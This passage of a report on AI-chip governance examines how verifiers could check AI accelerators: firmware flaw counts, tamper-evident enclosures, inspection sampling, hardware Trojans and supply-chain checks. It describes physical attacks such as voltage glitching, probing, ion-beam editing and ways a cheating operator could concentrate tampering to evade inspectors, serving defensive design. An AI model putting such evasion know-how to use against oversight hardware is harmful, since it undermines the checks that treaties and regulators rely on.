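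Nvidia has since become more open to outside testing. In July 2025, the same month as the criticism, it announced programmes with Intigriti, a company that pays independent hackers to find flaws. *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) describes an unpaid programme for reporting flaws in anything Nvidia owns or makes, and private paid programmes that include "core AI elements". Nvidia credits outside researchers with finding several flaws it catalogued in 2026. Still, accepting reports from volunteers is a much less demanding test than giving a skilled team a chip's design and several months to break it.

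Nvidia now has public and private bug bounty programmes, so the complaint that it had none is out of date, although its *Report Vulnerability* page still said in August 2026 that there was no bounty. The public programme pays between $150 and $15,000. It covers only the CUDA Toolkit and the Container Toolkit, which developers use to write and run programs for GPUs, so it would pay nothing to a researcher who opened an H100 and extracted its key. The private programmes may cover more.

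Baker and colleagues report that even companies with larger bug bounties rarely offer more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw. At their estimate of $30,000 per H100, a flaw that let smugglers use 10,000 of them would affect $300 million worth of chips. A criminal buyer could easily outbid chipmakers for such a flaw.

Chipmakers also have reasons to put speed before security. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to sacrifice performance. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws came from techniques that made processors faster, and Intel blames a similar choice for StackWarp, a more recent flaw in AMD processors. StackWarp has a severity score of only 3.2, even though an attacker who already controls the host computer could use it to take full control of a confidential virtual machine. Most attackers would find it hard to gain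 control of the host, but an operator under verification has it from the start.

Better hardware can reduce the loss of speed. For instance, Intel's encrypted link between processors and GPUs lets them exchange data directly with less extra work. But chipmakers would still have to delay a product if testers found a serious flaw shortly before its release, and Baker and colleagues think commercial pressure favours releasing it anyway.

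The criticism about repairs remains the most valid, because a flaw in a circuit or in read-only memory is still permanent. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* argues that some recent flaws affecting confidential computing began in hardware rather than firmware. Intel also pointed out that AMD had marked 78 flaws "no fix planned", according to Windows Central's *Intel's bold security claims*. Some of those flaws may have been minor or confined to old products, so the number alone doesn't show how much risk remained.

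Flaws can also go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers revealed SinkClose in 2024, but it affected AMD processors dating back to 2006. If a verifier learned of a permanent flaw like this in an AI chip, it could stop accepting attestations from the affected chips and rely on checks outside the chip. The alternative would be to replace them, possibly by the million.

### What 55 flaws mean

Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 flaws in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. SecurityWeek gives seven for Intel's root-of-trust firmware. Bryant adds that AMD reported 4.4 times as many flaws as Intel in root-of-trust firmware, and 1.8 times as many in confidential-computing firmware. Taken together, these figures imply roughly the following split:

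| Type of firmware | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | 7 | 31 |
| Confidential computing | 6 | 11 |

All 55 flaws therefore concern ordinary processors and are only indirect evidence about AI accelerators. Bryant also says Nvidia's GPU products had 18 flaws in 2024, all of high severity. SecurityWeek reports ten GPU flaws for Intel, which sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. These totals cover GPU products in general, so they don't measure the security of the root of trust.

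A high number of reported flaws can mean that a product was poorly designed or that people searched it thoroughly. 2023 was the first full calendar year in which AMD reported flaws found by its own staff, so its earlier totals would have looked better even if its products were worse. Gloria Z warns against treating a large number of flaws as proof that confidential computing can't work, because any complex system will have some.

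Intel's figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to 183 flaws in the two kinds of firmware, or 61 a year, which suggests that more remain. Both companies have worked on these features for years, and confidential computing on GPUs is less mature. An operator who wanted to cheat would need only one flaw that the verifier didn't know about.

### How to build a more secure chip

Chipmakers could put the most important security functions in a small, separate block. It would hold the secret key, check signatures and count certificates, and accept only a few simple commands from the rest of the chip. Engineers could then redesign the accelerator for each generation without changing the block, so earlier testing of the block would still be useful.

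They could also publish the block's design, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for FlexHEG's checking processor. OpenTitan and Caliptra develop open designs for roots of trust, and Gloria Z notes that such designs are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. A buyer would still have to check that the factory had followed the published design.

Engineers can examine a small design much more thoroughly than a whole accelerator. An ordinary test feeds a circuit particular inputs and checks the results. If the circuit takes a 128-bit input, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take about 10²² years. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a statement is true for every possible input. For example, engineers might try to prove that no series of commands can make the circuit reveal its key.

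Intel uses formal verification to check how circuits respond to malformed or malicious inputs, which normal testing often neglects. The method can also prove that a repair works in every case and doesn't create a new fault. But the computing required grows very quickly with the size of the circuit, so the method suits a small security block much better than an entire GPU. Engineers can also miss a flaw if they don't specify the right statement to prove.

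A proof about the design's logic can't rule out every physical weakness. Lee and colleagues explain that some flaws arise from inherent properties of the hardware, such as power use that varies with the data. Designers can add defences but can't simply remove the cause. Outside testers therefore need to attack real chips as well as examine the design.

The order of testing matters because changing a design costs much less than making a new chip. Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes and running pilot programmes, then having leading security teams attack them before large-scale manufacture starts. Intel's own staff already look for security faults in designs before production. Intel says 80% fewer security flaws have escaped its checks in products developed since 2019, when it extended its security rules to each component. That is the company's own figure, but it suggests that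 methodical work before release can help.

Nvidia may have more to improve. Intel cites a 2024 study by ABI Research, a market research firm, that scored five chip companies on their security practices:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Intel | 82.2 |
| Qualcomm | 68.5 |
| AMD | 65.0 |
| Nvidia | 61.7 |
| Arm | 45.3 |

The study compared how companies develop and test their products, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular chip is insecure.

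Baker and colleagues expect the full approach to be slow, expensive and technically difficult. A chipmaker might have to disclose valuable designs, wait for outside tests and give up some techniques that make its chips faster. A separate block could reduce the delay, because testers could work on it while engineers finished the rest of the accelerator. Even so, Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new checking hardware to leading accelerators would take one to four years, which suggests that no secure design will reach most data centres soon.

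### The example of phones

Secure hardware in general has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Baker and colleagues also list secure boot failures at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia, and on Android phones. So a well-known maker and an official certificate don't guarantee security, even against attackers with small budgets.

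The record can improve, as it has for phones. In the early and mid-2010s, iPhone owners often "jailbroke" their phones, getting around secure boot to run software Apple hadn't approved. Baker and colleagues quote CNAS as saying that publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't had a system update for several years. The comparison is useful because phone owners, like operators of AI chips, can open the device they are attacking.

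However, CNAS's claim covers only publicly known methods, and a state might keep a better one secret. Apple could also learn from more than a decade of attacks by a huge number of phone owners. Far fewer independent researchers can afford to damage a $30,000 chip, so flaws in AI accelerators may take longer to find. Phones are therefore good evidence that chipmakers can make attacks by owners much harder, but weaker evidence that they have done so for AI chips.

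### Tests that would settle the question

The best evidence would come from giving several skilled teams physical access to Nvidia's latest chips, along with the design of the root of trust, and paying them well for any successful attack. Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, or tests by intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies would know more about how states attack hardware, but they might keep a useful flaw secret. Other governments would be more likely to believe a competition with published results.

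The teams would need to report the cost of the first successful attack and the cost of repeating it on each additional chip. Suppose they spent $1 million developing a way to extract keys, then $50,000 per chip to use it. A smuggler would gain little by spending $50,000 to hide a $30,000 chip, so location checks could still deter most smuggling. A state could extract the keys of 10,000 chips for about $500 million, and might pay that to avoid giving up a powerful AI model. A software flaw that worked on every chip would be worse, because repeating the attack would cost almost nothing and even small smugglers could afford it.

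If well-funded teams tried to break the chips' security for a year or two and failed, verifiers would have a much better reason to trust the chips than any maker's description of its security features. The result would apply only to the chips and firmware the teams tested, so chipmakers would have to submit each new generation for testing as well.

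## Tamper-proof or only tamper-evident

Even a chip with no design flaws has to withstand physical tampering by its owner. A buyer or a rival state may keep accelerators for years, and can take some apart to learn how to attack the rest. Network taps and guarantee processors have the same problem because they are also in the prover's building. If the hardware can't resist tampering, the verifier will also need people on site.

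An attacker with a good laboratory can strip off a chip's packaging and touch its wires with microscopic needles to read a key as it passes, or use a focused ion beam to cut connections inside the chip and add new ones. A cheaper method, voltage glitching, disturbs the power supply at the moment when secure boot checks a signature, so that the chip accepts firmware it should reject. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that designers often defend against glitches by repeating the check and comparing the results. An attacker can also measure a chip's power use, which sometimes reveals a key without anyone opening the chip.

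### Protection from the chip to the building

Sensors on the chip can detect the conditions that an attack creates, such as laser light, radiation, an abnormal voltage or a sudden change in temperature. Designers can also cover the chip, or line the walls of a box, with a mesh of fine wire in a dense winding pattern. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and a circuit raises the alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't stop it by disabling one.

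A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a device's identity from tiny variations in manufacturing. For example, when certain memory cells receive power, each settles at 0 or 1 because of small differences between its transistors, and the resulting pattern can serve as a key. Nobody can read the key from a chip that is switched off, because the chip doesn't store it. An enclosure can work the same way if the key comes from the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls. Cutting through a wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign anything with it.

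Such an enclosure needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. An attacker might also read the key from the wires that carry it when the chip uses it. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the accelerator can't run without data that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware, and a state could then use it to unlock all its chips.

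A tamper-responsive enclosure monitors its walls continuously, using a battery when the mains power is off, and erases its keys if it detects a break-in. The verifier could learn of the break-in by requiring every device to send a regular "all OK" message and investigating any that stopped. But an accelerator whose keys are gone can still do arithmetic for a forbidden project. To prevent this, the enclosure has to destroy the chip as well. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do it:

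- Large capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. This is the easiest method to add to existing hardware.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, could scramble the chip's logic. Designers would have to spread thousands or millions of them across the chip before manufacture.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

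An attacker might respond by cutting the power and waiting for the battery to run down. An early FlexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggests a circuit that needs electricity to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so that losing power sets it off. The device would then need power even in transit. In a sealed rack of 72 chips worth $30,000 each, one false alarm from a flat battery or a faulty sensor could destroy about $2.2 million of hardware.

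Seals, cameras and guards protect whole rooms and buildings. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a door or a casing, but only if it is hard to copy or repair. Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, though they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. Most data centres already have cameras, and Harack and colleagues would add infrared cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors. These could reveal that somebody had moved or opened a machine without revealing what it was computing.

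### Why a server is harder to seal than a payment module

Banks already keep the keys for card payments in sealed modules. The US government's standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. At level 4, the highest, a protective envelope must be very likely to detect penetration from any direction. The device must then immediately erase its unprotected keys, even without external power. It must also protect those keys when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range.

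In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating under the FIPS 140 standards, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. The makers reveal little about their defences, so outsiders can't judge how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. The standard also requires less than a binding AI treaty would. A payment module is useless to a thief once it has erased its keys, but a stolen accelerator would still be useful after erasing its own.

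A payment module gives off little heat, but the 72 chips in a rack of Nvidia B200s can produce about 86 kilowatts, at up to 1,200 watts each. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, which might also let a probe in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallized foam with no straight path through it, and using radio signals to detect any change in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would have to cross the wall.

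Cables that pass through the enclosure wall create a similar problem, because an attacker could read or alter the data they carry. Designers can encrypt that data, as in FlexHEG, or make the enclosure large enough to contain the cables.

Repairs are probably the hardest problem, because anyone who can open the enclosure to replace a part can also tamper with it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Even if all 466 were unexpected, that is about 363 hardware faults, or one per chip every six and a half years. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips would have about 11 faults a year, though many would need only a restart.

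A manufacturer could instead include spare chips and leave the rack sealed. If one fault in ten permanently disabled a chip, a rack would lose about one chip a year, so four spares would last about four years on average. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in Nvidia's racks, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

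### How much protection is enough

FlexHEG began with the most ambitious requirement. The 2024 memo required that nobody be able to bypass the checks, even by "highly sophisticated physical tampering", without permanently disabling the device. This was supposed to make human inspections unnecessary. According to the memo, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

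Petrie and Aarne still treat the enclosure as an engineering project, but their first goal is more modest: a tamper-evident enclosure that engineers could adapt from existing seals, locks and cameras and add to data centres within one to three years. Outside teams would test it by attacking it. Protection against a state that openly tries to break in might become a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to classified research. They acknowledge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost of breaking each additional device is hard to estimate. Their plan also relies on random inspections, which the memo had hoped to avoid.

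Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that absolute protection is the wrong standard. The protection should match the attacker:

| Attacker | Likely methods | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised work, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded group in a country that tolerates it | Voltage glitches, measuring power use or radio emissions | Make cheating cost more than complying |
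| State with chip-analysis laboratories | Ion-beam editing, probing, hidden circuits added before delivery | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks secure boot and signed firmware can, in principle, stop the first group of attacks. The second group is a greater danger to the thousands of small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for circuits that detect glitches and disguise power use. A sealed enclosure, by contrast, can concentrate its defences in one wall.

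For states, Ansari takes as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but tries to make sure it would notice. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. A verifier could therefore tolerate a few successful attacks if a larger campaign would leave traces.

This is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members want to cheat in secret. It does much less against a state that openly leaves the treaty, because that state no longer cares what inspectors find. Petrie and Aarne imagine such a state assigning thousands of experts to the problem and setting up a process to disable the protection on one machine after another. Ansari's claim about cost also depends on what the attacker needs. Unlocking 10,000 chips might require 10,000 separate operations, but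 stealing a model's weights might require only one.

Physical evidence also can't reveal every attack. An operator who exploits a firmware flaw, or works out a key by measuring power use from outside, may leave the enclosure intact. The verifier would need other defenses, such as refusing signatures from firmware with known flaws.

Cankaya, in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is less confident that tampering would leave detectable traces. A verifier doesn't know everything a rival state can do, so it can't be sure that a seal would reveal the rival's best attack. Cankaya thinks full protection against a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, "if ever". The paper therefore proposes that cameras, sensors or guards monitor the verification equipment for as long as it is in use, with seals and PUFs only as an extra layer.

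Under this plan, the verifier would continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the cables of its own devices, and everyone who entered and what they touched. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers, but would send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check a random sample of seals and simple components from time to time. The prover might insist on inspectors from different backgrounds who watched one another, in case a rival had recruited one of them to steal secrets.

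Constant monitoring makes it harder for the prover to benefit from practice. A state could build a replica of the verification system and rehearse an attack in secret until it worked every time. On the real system, it would also have to get tools past the guards, without a single mistake if it wanted to stay hidden. In a working draft, Cankaya presents these claims as assumptions based on research and conversations with security experts, and invites readers to dispute them.

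On all three positions, a capable state could probably get into a sealed box that nobody was watching. They differ mainly on whether an inspector who arrived months later could tell. If so, a verifier could rely on seals and occasional visits; otherwise, at least under a treaty between rival states, it needs the continuous monitoring that Cankaya recommends. A government enforcing export controls can't easily post guards in every foreign data centre. But it mostly faces the first two groups in Ansari's table, so making tampering expensive may be enough.

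### From one chip to a whole building

The verifier also has to decide how much to put inside each protected boundary. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, because they don't have to fit a particular chip so closely. But a larger enclosure has more surface to attack, and a single break-in exposes more accelerators.

Harack and colleagues compare several sizes. The fault rates below assume that the estimate from Llama 3 applies to every chip:

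| Enclosure | What it protects | Who needs to enter | Hardware faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | Keys and circuits on the chip | Nobody, because owners replace the whole chip | One in 6.5 years |
| Pod (72 chips) | Accelerators and the fast links between them | Repair staff, with an inspector present | 11 a year |
| Shipping container (two such pods) | A small data centre that can move | Nobody on site; it returns to a shared facility for repairs | 22 a year |
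| Building (16,000 chips) | All the equipment and its cabling | Repair staff daily; inspectors at installation, for changes and for surprise or random checks | About 7 a day |

Enclosing only the chip protects it starting early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need an ion beam or similar equipment to alter its circuits. But this leaves the links between chips exposed. A larger enclosure around the chip would make tampering harder, because the attacker would first have to get the equipment inside.

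A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together on one job. Harack and colleagues consider this a useful size because it matches how developers train and run models. They suggest leaving a gap of at least a few feet around each pod to make eavesdropping harder. The chips inside could also answer a signed challenge every few seconds, which would give an owner little time to modify one unnoticed. However, AI chips fail so often that a missed reply is only weak evidence of tampering.

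The shipping container is meant for armed forces that want to hide where their computers are. Both sides would inspect the hardware in a shared facility and seal the container, and the owner could then take it anywhere. If it stopped communicating for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back. Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative, partly because the anti-tamper sensors could reveal the container's location. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out where the container was from when its sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce that risk.

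Inspectors can use methods from nuclear arms control to check a whole building's layout, equipment and connections. They would be there constantly during installation and much less often afterwards. But with about seven faults a day, repair staff would probably go in and out daily, so cameras or guards would have to cover the time between inspections.

A data centre with 10,000 chips would have about four faults a day whether its owner sealed the chips individually or in racks. Replacing an individually sealed chip exposes no other chip, while opening a rack exposes all 72. Sealing chips individually inside a guarded building would therefore limit how many chips each repair exposes. However, chipmakers would have to design the individual packages, and a verifier could start guarding existing buildings much sooner.

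### How many devices to inspect

Inspectors can examine a random sample of devices instead of every one. The chance that a sample of *n* devices includes an altered one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for tapped records, where *p* is now the share of altered devices. If that share is 1%, 300 random inspections have a 95% chance of including an altered device.

The formula assumes that an inspector who examines an altered unit recognizes the tampering. If each altered unit has only a probability *d* of being recognized, *p* becomes *p* × *d*, and 300 inspections are worth much less:

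| Chance of recognizing an altered unit | Chance of catching a cheat if 1% are altered | If 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 3.0% |

More inspections can make up for inspectors' occasional mistakes, but not for a tampering method that leaves no visible trace. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival has found such a method. If 1% of units were altered, 300 inspections that never miss a visible trace would have about a 48% chance of exposing the tampering, and no number of inspections could raise that above 50%. Cankaya's doubts therefore matter a great deal for an arrangement based mainly on seals.

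Random inspection also works best when cheating requires many altered units. Harack and colleagues describe a case in which one modified device inside a protected pod is enough to give an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data. Inspectors would have to examine 95,000 of 100,000 devices to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered one.

Sealing large enclosures leaves fewer things to inspect, but it also lets a cheating operator concentrate the tampering in a few of them. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips in 139 racks, and the operator has altered 100 chips. If the altered chips are scattered and every chip has its own seal, inspecting about 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If only the racks are sealed, the operator could put all 100 altered chips in two racks, and inspectors would have to check 108 of the 139 racks for the same chance.

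Spreading the inspections over time gives a cheating operator longer to profit. A verifier who checked 75 chips every three months would check 300 in a year, but an operator who had altered 1% of the chips would have a 47% chance of escaping detection at the first visit.

### Testing a real enclosure

Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had built FlexHEG or Petrie's off-switch or tested either against physical attack. Until somebody publishes such a test, claims about how well an enclosure would protect an AI server are mostly inferences from smaller devices.

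A useful test would start with several identical enclosures around working, fully cooled servers. The attackers should get spare copies to practise on, since a state could build replicas. They would then open some of the enclosures, change something inside, repair the damage and mix them with untouched ones. Inspectors would try to pick out the altered enclosures without being told which they were. If they recognized all 30 out of 30 altered enclosures, a verifier could be 95% confident that inspectors would miss fewer than about one in ten attacks of that kind.

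The enclosures would also have to run for months under normal conditions, including repairs. In a data centre with 139 racks, one false alarm per rack per year would mean an investigation every two or three days. If the alarm also destroyed the chips, hardly any operator would accept it. More false alarms would be tolerable with a tamper-evident enclosure, as long as inspectors could quickly tell a faulty sensor from a break-in.

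## Whether one side can trust a chip the other side made

Even a perfect enclosure protects a chip only from changes made after it is sealed. It would also protect any hidden function the manufacturer had already built in.

Off-chip devices have the same problem because they also contain chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that even a simple network tap needs a signal processor to turn light into bits before it can hash them. Baker and colleagues consider the problem worse for on-chip checks, where the same chip does the AI work and reports on it. To make the reports more trustworthy, a company might have to delay the whole chip or change suppliers.

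A separate device can at least come from a maker the verifier trusts, but then the prover has to worry about exposing its data. An American tap in a Chinese data centre would read everything that passed through it. If China made the tap instead, the data would be safe, but the tap might send the Americans false hashes.

### Where a hidden function could enter

Engineers call a malicious change to a chip a "hardware Trojan". Puschner, Moos and colleagues write in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2022) that it might switch the chip off or leak information. They trace the first public discussion of the danger to the US Defense Department in 2005.

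Many companies handle a chip before it reaches its user. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* traces the usual route, and a dishonest party could interfere at each stage:

| Stage | Who does the work | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip company, sometimes with an outside design house | The chip's logic |
| Layout | Design house, using other companies' software | The drawing of every transistor and wire |
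| Masks | Factory or a specialist supplier | The stencils that print the drawing on silicon |
| Manufacture | Factory | The silicon itself |
| Packaging and assembly | Packaging company, then server maker | The whole chip, if somebody swaps it for another |

Even an honest chip company can't vouch for all these stages. HiPEAC notes that much of the design software comes from outside companies that keep its code secret.

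Ordinary tests can't rule out a hidden function that stays dormant until a signal or a preset date triggers it. In Tom's Hardware's *University Researchers Invent Solution To Protect Chips Against Manufacturing Sabotage*, a researcher named Garg describes a chip that passes every test after manufacture and starts misbehaving two years later.

Testers can also look for the extra power that an added circuit uses. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that such measurements typically find only additions larger than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design. On an H100, a ten-thousandth is 8 million transistors. A hidden off-switch the size of one of Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks would be 200 times too small to detect this way. Designers could add circuits that detect alterations, but a dishonest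 factory could alter those too.

The remaining option is to open the chip and inspect it. But researchers have demonstrated alterations that are nearly invisible under an electron microscope, and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) suggests that imaging a whole chip with enough sensitivity to detect them would be expensive and difficult.

### Three decades of nuclear electronics

Nuclear arms control had the same problem long before AI. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurements could reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Researchers tried to build "information barriers", devices that take the measurements and show the inspector only a yes or a no. The host has to trust that the device doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that it wouldn't show a yes for an empty container.

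Cankaya's overview describes two such systems. CIVET runs software that the two sides developed together, on hardware simple enough for both to inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware to apply one logical operation to a compressed radiation measurement in an isolated environment. Both show that rivals can work with very simple electronics if the answer they need is also simple.

According to Cankaya, the research then stalled, and after three decades nobody had produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple single-purpose chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

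Verifying AI takes far more computing than checking a warhead. A language model with 13 billion weights performs roughly 26 billion operations for each word or part of a word it produces, so a device that re-runs such a model can't be as simple as CIVET or TRIS. Either engineers have to become much better at checking complex chips, or the two sides need an arrangement in which neither relies on the other's chips.

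### Open designs, watched factories and microscopes

One way to check a chip is to publish its design and compare the design with images of the finished chip, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for FlexHEG's checking processor. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) explores the same approach for confidential computing.

Two rival states could start by agreeing on a chip design that both can read. This would deal with functions hidden in the logic, but the software that turns the logic into a layout could still add others. Each side could use its own tools to check that the layout does what the design specifies and nothing else. They could then compare the finished chips with the checked layout.

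Inspectors could also watch the factory at work. The US Defense Department is developing an approach called "quantifiable assurance", in which commercial chip companies collect and analyse data from each step of design and production, according to a congressional report quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a 2021 patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, describes one way to use such data. The method builds a three-dimensional image of the chip from production-line measurements and compares it with an image built from the design.

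This could reveal a change during production without destroying the chip. However, the measurements come from the factory's own instruments. The Pentagon can work with companies it mostly trusts, but a rival's inspectors would need to confirm that the instruments had not been rigged. They would also see valuable manufacturing secrets.

Laboratories can gather evidence from a finished chip without relying on the factory's honesty. They can polish or etch away its layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to compare the photographs with the layout. People then examine the differences.

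Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations (smaller numbers mean smaller, denser components). A "red team" made small changes to the layouts to stand in for Trojans, and a "blue team" tried to find every difference between layout and chip. The researchers thought the results should "spark optimism", according to IACR (2022), the cryptographers' association that announced the study.

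The blue team missed some changes on the smallest chips. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, researcher Steffen Becker said that cleaner rooms, machine learning and microscopes designed for chips could improve detection. But leading AI chips are several generations denser than 28-nanometre chips, and the study provides no evidence about them. There isn't much public evidence from elsewhere either. *Unlocking Hardware Security*, by Walendy, e7p and Becker, notes that the industry knows these techniques fairly well but has published hardly any comprehensive case studies.

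The size of an AI chip is a further obstacle. An H100's die covers about 814 square millimetres. Suppose a microscope records one pixel every 5 nanometres, at 10 million pixels a second:

| | H100-sized chip | Small checking processor |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 814 mm² | 10 mm² |
| Pixel spacing | 5 nm | 20 nm |
| Pixels per layer | 33 trillion | 25 billion |
| Scanning time per layer | 38 days | 42 minutes |

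The second column assumes that an older, coarser manufacturing process would be good enough for the checking processor. A large chip has more than a dozen layers, though the upper ones are coarser and would take less time to image. Some layers also need higher-quality images than others. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* cites an estimate that high-quality images of the layer connecting the transistors to the wiring cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer.

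False alarms would add to the work. If the software wrongly flagged one in a million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, people would have to examine 80,000 of them. At five minutes each, that would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years for one person working full time.

### What a destroyed sample can prove

Taking a chip apart layer by layer to inspect it makes it unusable. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, considers how buyers could draw chips at random and destroy some of them, so that nobody has to rely on the manufacturer's honesty. The notes mention X-ray scanning as a possible future alternative.

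The number of chips the laboratories have to destroy depends on how the chips were altered. If somebody changed the masks, every chip made with them is altered, and thoroughly scanning one could be enough. If somebody swapped 1% of the chips after manufacture, laboratories would again need 300 random chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At 38 days per chip, scanning one layer of 300 chips the size of an H100 would take 31 years of microscope time, compared with about nine days for 300 of the small checking processors.

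Destroying randomly chosen chips to test them is as bad as random inspection at finding a single altered chip. If a factory made 1,000 processors for network taps and a rival altered the one meant for its most secret data centre, laboratories would have to destroy 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Keeping the maker from knowing where each processor will go would work better. The parties could also draw the sample after delivery, so that the rival couldn't swap chips once testing was over.

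The microscopes and comparison software used to check a chip run on chips too. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain company Flashbots, lists trusting the checker among the problems to solve, along with making the design verifiable, obtaining a trustworthy reference and finding a way to analyse the chip. Rival states could partly avoid having to trust the same checker by splitting each sample and scanning the halves in their own laboratories. Flashbots thinks a verifiable supply chain is "within reach", citing existing research on its parts, but nobody has yet shown that those parts work together on a leading AI chip.

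Each method also misses something that another may find:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an open design | Functions hidden in the logic | Changes during layout or manufacture |
| Testing the chip | Wrong results | Functions that stay dormant during the tests |
| Watching manufacture | Unexpected steps or measurements | False data, or a chip swapped later |
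| Scanning a sample | Differences from the layout | Flaws in the layout itself, the subtlest changes, and altered chips outside the sample |

Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume that the original layout has no backdoors. Their method can show that a factory followed that layout, but someone else has to check the layout itself.

### Assurance in tiers

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the University of Oxford's AI governance programme, reaches a similar conclusion about the whole production chain. It maps the most damaging attacks from design through manufacture, evaluates the existing defences, and finds that no single technique provides enough protection.

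They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. A treaty might require scans of many of the processors that hold keys or judge compliance, and only a few of the accelerators. The chips that control cooling pumps might need only ordinary tests, provided they couldn't communicate with anything important.

Layering detection methods helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. If three methods each missed 30% of alterations, and their failures were independent, only 2.7% of alterations would escape all three. A state that knew the methods in advance would look for an alteration that exploited the weaknesses of all three, so the real figure could be much higher.

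Ilhan and colleagues propose that neutral third-party authorities do the checking, using ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. This might overcome factory owners' reluctance to admit a rival's inspectors. But the authorities would need people who understand the most advanced factories, and most of those people probably work for the few companies involved. China and the United States would also have to agree on who was neutral.

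### One request through Cankaya's design

Cankaya's overview recommends that researchers give much lower priority to developing general-purpose processors and accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Each side would instead use its own chips, arranged so that each side's chips check the other's. Neither state would trust a foreign-made processor, even after inspecting it. Both sides would need to trust only the parts that direct the flow of data, such as glass fibres.

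Suppose Americans are verifying a Chinese data centre, and a user asks a chatbot running there for a recipe. The request arrives over an optical fibre, where a splitter sends a copy of the light to an American tap. The tap hashes the request together with any other traffic passing at the time, such as a file transfer or another user's chat. It also hashes the answer when it leaves over the same link.

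The tap sends only hashes. It leaves out timestamps because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives. The Chinese operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else got out.

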